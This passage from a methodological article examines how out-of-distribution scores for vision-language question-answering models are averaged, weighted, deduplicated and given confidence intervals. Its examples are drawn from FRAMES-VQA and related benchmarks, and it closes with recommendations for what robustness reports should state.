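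A shifted dataset can also be easier than the ID data. Every version of the model did better on IV-VQA than on the ID questions, by eight points after ordinary tuning. IV-VQA includes only questions on which all ten annotators agreed, which makes them unusually clear. Including it in an OOD average raises the average for a reason unrelated to robustness.

### Three averages of the same scores

A macro-average gives every dataset the same weight, and a micro-average gives every question the same weight. If A_d is the accuracy on dataset d, n_d is its number of questions and D is the number of datasets, then

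macro-average = (1/D) × Σ A_d

micro-average = Σ (n_d × A_d) / Σ n_d

The overall figure in FRAMES-VQA is a macro-average over nine datasets. Because six of them are near OOD, the near OOD datasets carry two thirds of the weight. For ordinary tuning, the calculation is

(6 × 75.08 + 3 × 37.77) / 9 = 62.64

This ratio comes from the number of datasets the researchers placed in each category, and nothing about the task requires it. The table shows two other weightings of the same scores.

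| Weighting | Share of near OOD | Ordinary tuning | FTP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dataset equal (macro) | 66.7% | 62.64 | 62.18 | 63.55 |
| Near and far equal | 50% | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Every question equal (micro) | 97.8% | 82.6 | 79.1 | 83.5 |

Ordinary tuning beats FTP by half a point in the macro-average and by 3.5 points in the micro-average, but loses by 0.7 points when near and far OOD count equally. The two methods swap places when near OOD has about 60% of the weight, which is not far below its actual share. SPD comes first under all three weightings, so the claim that it does best overall is much safer, though FTP would overtake it if far OOD had more than about 54% of the weight.

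The micro-average barely reflects far OOD performance, because the far OOD datasets contain only 2.2% of the questions. VQA-CP, VQA-Rephrasings and IV-VQA together contain 85%. These three are large mainly because they were easy to make from existing questions and pictures, whereas the questions in VizWiz came from blind people who needed an answer. A micro-average makes sense when the questions are a random sample of what users will ask, but these nine datasets were not assembled that way.

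The best weighting of the datasets depends on how the model will be used. Someone building an app for blind people might give most of the weight to VizWiz and TextVQA, and would then prefer FTP to SPD. But that preference may not carry over to a different model. When Huang and colleagues tuned LLaVA-7B on a tenth of the data, FTP averaged 26.21% on far OOD, below ordinary tuning (28.67%) and SPD (29.98%). When they tuned all of PaliGemma's parameters, instead of a small set of added ones, on a tenth of the data, FTP did better than ordinary tuning on both near and far OOD.

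An average can also combine different kinds of measurement. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020) tested early pretrained models on nine robustness benchmarks and averaged the results into a single score called Meta-Ave. Seven of the benchmarks use measures where higher is better, such as accuracy. The other two, IV-VQA and CV-VQA, measure how often a model's answer wrongly flips, so their flip rates enter the average as negative numbers. A perfect model would therefore contribute 100 on an accuracy benchmark but zero on IV-VQA or CV-VQA.

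This difference in zero points doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes every model's average by the same amount. The scale of each measure can affect the ranking. For a chart in the same paper, Li and colleagues multiplied the IV-VQA flip rate by five. Doing this in the average would have given IV-VQA five times as much influence.

The published Meta-Ave figures also match an average over ten columns, not nine. The tenth is ordinary VQA v2, so this measure of robustness includes an in-distribution score. Li and colleagues' own training method raised the Meta-Ave of the smaller UNITER model from 40.98 to 42.80. More than a third of that gain came from one set of yes/no questions, on which the original model had scored exactly 50%.

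### Do the datasets provide separate evidence?

Nine datasets provide less evidence if they share many questions. Agrawal and colleagues made VQA-CP by pooling VQA v2 questions, about 67% of which came from the training set. If the VQA-CP test set has the same proportion, PaliGemma was tuned on roughly 148,000 of its 219,928 questions.

Huang and colleagues don't mention removing these questions, and the number they list matches the full VQA-CP test set, so the overlap probably remained.

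The scores don't suggest that memorised answers inflated the result, though. After ordinary tuning, the model scored 86.29% on VQA v2 validation and 86.21% on VQA-CP. If it had memorised many training answers, it should have done better on VQA-CP. The untuned model scored 54.42% and 54.29%, and each of the seven versions in the study had two scores within half a point of each other. Memorisation could have raised the VQA-CP score while a shift in the answers lowered it, but the two effects are unlikely to have cancelled out almost exactly for all seven versions.

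The simplest explanation is that VQA-CP is hardly OOD for PaliGemma. The test answers are shifted only for a model trained on VQA-CP's own training set. PaliGemma was trained on VQA v2, where the test's combinations of questions' opening words and answers are common. VQA-CP therefore serves as a second ID test here, although it counts towards the near OOD average.

Excluding VQA-CP reverses the order of ordinary tuning and FTP. Their macro-averages over the remaining eight datasets are 59.69% and 59.77%, respectively. The difference is tiny with or without VQA-CP, which is a good reason not to draw a conclusion from it.

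VQA-CE has a different kind of overlap, because Dancette and colleagues took its questions from the VQA v2 validation set. Huang and colleagues used that set both to report ID accuracy and to choose between trained models, so the VQA-CE questions influenced the choice. The effect is probably small, because they chose by accuracy on the whole set and the counterexamples make up only 30% of it.

The overlap also makes the gap between ID and VQA-CE look smaller than it is. The published scores imply that ordinary tuning reached about 92.4% on the validation questions outside VQA-CE, so the model is about 21 points worse on counterexamples than on other questions, rather than the 14.6 points in the table.

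VQA-Rephrasings also comes from VQA v2. A quarter of its questions are the original wordings from the VQA v2 validation set, so they are not shifted. Of the nine datasets, only AdVQA, TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA have questions that people wrote independently of VQA v2. FTP beats ordinary tuning on these four and loses on the other five.

Some researchers have excluded datasets that overlap with a model's pretraining data. Li and colleagues left IV-VQA, CV-VQA and VQA-CP out of their tests of LXMERT because its pretraining included the VQA v2 validation questions. They kept VQA-Rephrasings, which has the same problem, and suggest that the overlap explains LXMERT's high score there. Reich and Schultz instead pretrained LXMERT from scratch on each dataset split, so that no out-of-distribution questions could enter its training. They could do this only with a much smaller version of the model,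 and nobody could pretrain a current vision-language model again for every test.

Test sets can also overlap. The nine shifted sets in VQA-VS contain 218,943 entries in total, but Si and colleagues drew them all from a pool of 164,264 questions, so many questions must count more than once in the average. The question-type set is smaller than the key-object set and mostly contained in it, but only 49% of the key-object set is in the question-type set. Si and colleagues argue that most pairs of sets overlap little enough to justify separate tests. This supports reporting nine scores, but the scores are still not independent.

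### Measuring how far each dataset has shifted

The labels "near" and "far" are coarse, so Huang and colleagues also calculated a distance between each dataset and the VQA v2 training data. They represented each question, image or combination of the two as an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a neural network. If z is the embedding of a test example, μ is the average training embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings, then the Mahalanobis distance is

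S(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The covariance matrix describes how much each number varies in training and which numbers vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to unusual differences. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An example that differs from the average by 3 in only the first number has a distance of 3, while one that differs by 10 in only the second has a distance of 1. A dataset's shift score is the average distance of its examples.

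Larger shifts went with lower accuracy. After ordinary tuning, the correlation between shift and accuracy was −0.63 for questions, −0.74 for images and −0.78 for the two combined. These correlations are uncertain because each is based on only about ten datasets. With ten independent datasets, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.90 to 0 for questions and from −0.95 to −0.30 for the two combined. The datasets also form two clusters, with mostly low scores for far OOD and mostly high scores for near OOD. Two clusters can produce a strong correlation even if shift and accuracy are unrelated within each cluster.

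Distance doesn't measure difficulty or reliance on shortcuts. CV-VQA has the lowest shift score, yet the model with ordinary tuning scored 17 points lower on it than on the ID questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the low distance might be due to the dataset's small size or a flaw in it. But a small sample makes an average less precise without systematically lowering it. More likely, "How many" questions are so common in VQA v2 that their embeddings lie close to the average, while counting is hard.

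This method also can't detect a shift in the answers alone, because the embeddings represent only questions and images. A yellow banana and a green one can both have familiar embeddings even if the test set contains far more green bananas than the training set.

The distances are more useful for describing what is unusual about a dataset. In this benchmark, much of the shift is in the questions. Among the examples with the most unusual combinations of question and image, 46% had an unusual question about an ordinary image, 10% had an ordinary question about an unusual image, and 15% were unusual in both respects. Typical ID questions included "What color is the cat?", while OOD questions included "What is the name of the knot used on this tie?"

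Huang and colleagues also used the distances to regroup individual examples, regardless of which dataset they came from. They counted examples with a distance above 60 as OOD and compared the model's attention weights, which control how much one part of the input affects another, on ID and OOD examples. With ordinary tuning, attention from the question's words to the question itself was 1.90 times their attention to the image on ID examples, and 1.42 times on OOD examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on shortcuts in the text when a question is familiar. But the OOD examples probably include more questions about written text and small details, which require closer attention to the image anyway.

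### Alternatives to an average

The next table summarizes the nine OOD scores in three other ways: the lowest score (higher is better), the drop (lower is better), and the mean rank (lower is better).

| Summary | Zero-shot | Ordinary tuning | FTP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score on any dataset | 14.86 | 22.92 | 25.67 | 23.05 |
| ID accuracy minus OOD macro-average | 17.25 | 23.65 | 19.59 | 23.84 |
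| Mean rank over the nine datasets | 4.00 | 2.33 | 2.11 | 1.56 |

The top-ranked model depends on how the results are summarised. FTP ranks first by lowest score, the untuned model by drop from ID, and SPD by mean rank.

**Worst-group accuracy.** An average can hide a group of questions on which a model nearly always fails. Worst-group accuracy reports only the lowest result:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / questions in g)

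Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, used this measure to test 194 CLIP-type models, which match images to text. In one test, the models had to classify cars as urban or country vehicles. The background and a nearby object could each suggest the right or the wrong answer, which gives eight groups across the two types of car. Overall accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, predicted accuracy on the worst group poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst groups. On a simpler test with only one misleading attribute, the correlation was 0.68.

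The groups in that study separate cases where a shortcut works from cases where it fails, so a low score is informative. A low score is less informative when the groups are whole datasets. In FRAMES-VQA, the lowest score after tuning always comes from VizWiz, where the correct answer to many questions is "unanswerable", so the measure does not reflect results on the other eight datasets.

The choice between the worst case and the average also matters for VQA-VS. Si and colleagues chose the average over the worst case, and LMH lowered UpDn's average score. However, LMH slightly raised UpDn's lowest score, the one for question types, so it would count as an improvement if models were judged by their worst case.

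Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to chance when groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of eight groups of 100 questions, the lowest observed score will be about 74% on average. Adding more groups lowers this average further, even if the model stays the same.

**Drop from ID to OOD accuracy.** Si and colleagues recommend measuring robustness by subtracting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy when both scores come from the same trained model. In their 2022 comparison of datasets, Agrawal and colleagues used the drop in accuracy from VQA v2 to VQA-CP. Their Transformer models all dropped by at least 22%, while CF-VQA, a method designed to counter language priors, dropped by 10%. They concluded that designing for the specific problem helped more than a better architecture or more pretraining data. But this comparison involves retraining, so the two scores don't come from the same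 trained model. Success on VQA-CP also often didn't carry over to other tests.

A weak model can have a small drop because it has little accuracy to lose. The untuned PaliGemma has the smallest drop in the table and the lowest accuracy on every dataset. The relative gap in GQA-OOD has the same problem.

Any problem with the ID score also affects the drop. When Huang and colleagues tuned all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of the data, it scored 95.80% on VQA v2 validation, over nine points higher than the main version, which was trained on the full set. Its near-OOD average was 60.73%, so the drop was 35 points, compared with 11 in the main experiment. One would want to know why the ID score was so high before interpreting the larger drop as a loss of robustness.

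**Accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts.** Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for differences in ID accuracy. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy on familiar data would have led us to expect this. They define "effective robustness" as

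ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

where β is the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with the same ID accuracy typically reach. They estimated β by fitting a line to the scores of standard image classifiers, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On one shifted version of ImageNet the fit was almost perfect, and the best of the highly accurate models exceeded the prediction by only about two points.

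A method can have a positive ρ without being useful, because it can lower both accuracies and still end up above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure "relative robustness", the OOD accuracy with the method minus the OOD accuracy without it. On one video test, models trained to resist deliberately distorted images exceeded their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points, but for one common model design, this training lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points.

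FRAMES-VQA has too few models to estimate β properly, but a straight line through ordinary tuning and linear probing, which trains only the final layer, gives a rough illustration. FTP's OOD macro-average is 3.8 points above this line. But LP-FT, which trains the final layer first and the rest afterwards, is 3.0 points below it, so the methods don't follow the line closely enough for FTP's result to mean much. FTP's relative robustness is −0.46 points over all nine datasets and +4.18 on the far-OOD datasets, so this measure also depends on how the datasets are weighted.

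The trend can also be nonlinear. Taori and colleagues included a dataset of images that one classifier had misclassified. Models less accurate than that classifier scored close to chance on it, but scores rose steeply among more accurate models. AdVQA might show a similar pattern, because it includes only questions that one model answered incorrectly.

**Mean rank.** Ranking the models on each dataset and averaging the ranks keeps a dataset with large score differences from dominating:

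mean rank of model m = (1/D) × Σ (rank of m on dataset d)

This ignores the size of the differences. SPD's 0.13-point lead over ordinary tuning on VizWiz counts as much as FTP's 5.56-point lead over SPD on TextVQA.

The ranking of two models can also depend on which others are present. When only ordinary tuning and FTP are compared, ordinary tuning has the better mean rank, 1.44 to 1.56, because it wins on five of the nine datasets. Adding SPD puts FTP ahead, 2.11 to 2.33, even though neither method has changed. SPD takes first place from ordinary tuning on four of those five datasets, while FTP keeps first place on the four it had won.

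**Rescaling by chance.** Averaging a yes/no test with an open-ended one treats 50% on both as equal, although guessing would achieve it on the yes/no test. A common correction sets the guessing score c to zero:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

An accuracy of 75% becomes 50% on a balanced yes/no test and 67% with four options, and stays at 75% if guessing never works.

Open-ended VQA has no obvious value for c. One possibility is the score of the question-type prior, which is 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. With these values, MCB's accuracy of 59.71% on VQA v2 becomes 40.7% and its 36.33% on VQA-CP becomes 30.2%, so the drop shrinks from 23 points to about 10. But guessing from inverted frequencies scores 31.81% on VQA-CP, and using that as c lowers MCB's rescaled score there to 6.6%. Anyone rescaling the scores must therefore decide how much a guesser may know about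 the test.

Teney and colleagues doubted that a single number could describe a model's robustness. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends tests that vary the type and severity of distribution shift, with results shown as a profile, for example on a radar plot with one axis per setting.

A profile can support some conclusions without any choice of weights. SPD beats ordinary tuning on eight of the nine OOD datasets and loses on CV-VQA by half a point, so few reasonable weightings would reverse their order. FTP and ordinary tuning each win on several datasets, so their order depends on the weights. The profile also shows on which datasets each method wins, which is more useful to someone choosing between the two than a 0.46-point difference in their averages.

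### Uncertainty when datasets share images

The usual margin of error for an accuracy score assumes that each question is an independent observation. Questions about one image are not, because a model that misreads a blurred sign will probably get several of them wrong. The effective number of independent questions is approximately

n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of questions in each related group and r is the correlation between their results.

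VQA-Rephrasings shows how much this can matter. Li and colleagues report that the smaller UNITER model got 71.29% of single wordings right, and both wordings right in 63.95% of pairs with the same meaning. This implies a correlation of

r = (0.6395 − 0.7129²) / (0.7129 × 0.2871) = 0.64

With four wordings per group, the dataset's 162,000 questions provide about as much information as 55,000 independent ones, so the margin of error is about 1.7 times what the simple formula gives.

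Shared images link the datasets as well. *Visual Perturbation-aware Collaborative Learning for Overcoming the Language Prior Problem* (2022) notes that VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2 have the same images. IV-VQA, CV-VQA and VQA-CE also use photographs from VQA v2. The variance of a macro-average is

Var(macro) = (1/D²) × [Σ Var(A_d) + 2 × Σ Cov(A_d, A_e)]

where the last sum covers every pair of datasets d and e. If a model tends to be right or wrong about the same photographs in both, the covariance is positive, and leaving it out makes the average look more precise than it is.

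A bootstrap that resamples images can deal with both problems:

1. Draw images at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original collection. Treat an edited image and its original as one.
2. For each image drawn, include all its questions from every dataset.
3. Recalculate each dataset's accuracy and the average for both models, and record the difference between the models.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences gives the confidence interval.

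Testing both models on the same images removes much of the random variation from the difference between their scores, because many of the same questions are hard for both.

This interval accounts only for variation from the choice of images. Tuning the same model with a different random seed can also change the scores, and Huang and colleagues report a single result for each method.

The choice of datasets adds further uncertainty to predictions of performance on a new dataset. Across the nine OOD sets, the difference between ordinary tuning and FTP ranges from +7.6 points on VQA-CE to −7.0 on TextVQA, and the average difference of 0.46 points has a standard error of about 1.5. SPD's lead over ordinary tuning varies much less across datasets, so its average of 0.92 points has a standard error of about 0.26. Both calculations treat the datasets as independent, but the datasets overlap, so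 the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### What a report should state

A reader should be able to recalculate the combined score and see whether another reasonable choice would change the conclusion. For that, a report needs to state:

- **The reference data.** This includes the data used for tuning and for choosing between models. When Huang and colleagues tuned PaliGemma on GQA instead, VQA v2 became a far OOD dataset.
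- **The overlap.** Question and image identifiers make it possible to count how many test items also occur in the training data, the validation data or another test set. If the researchers removed any, they should give the remaining numbers.
- **Every separate score.** Each one needs the number of questions, the marking rule and the score of a simple guesser. The ID score should come from questions that played no part in choosing the model.
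- **The weights and the reason for them.** Researchers should fix these before they see the results, then show at least one alternative. If the order of two models changes, the report should not name an overall winner.
- **The uncertainty.** Confidence intervals should treat questions about the same image as related.
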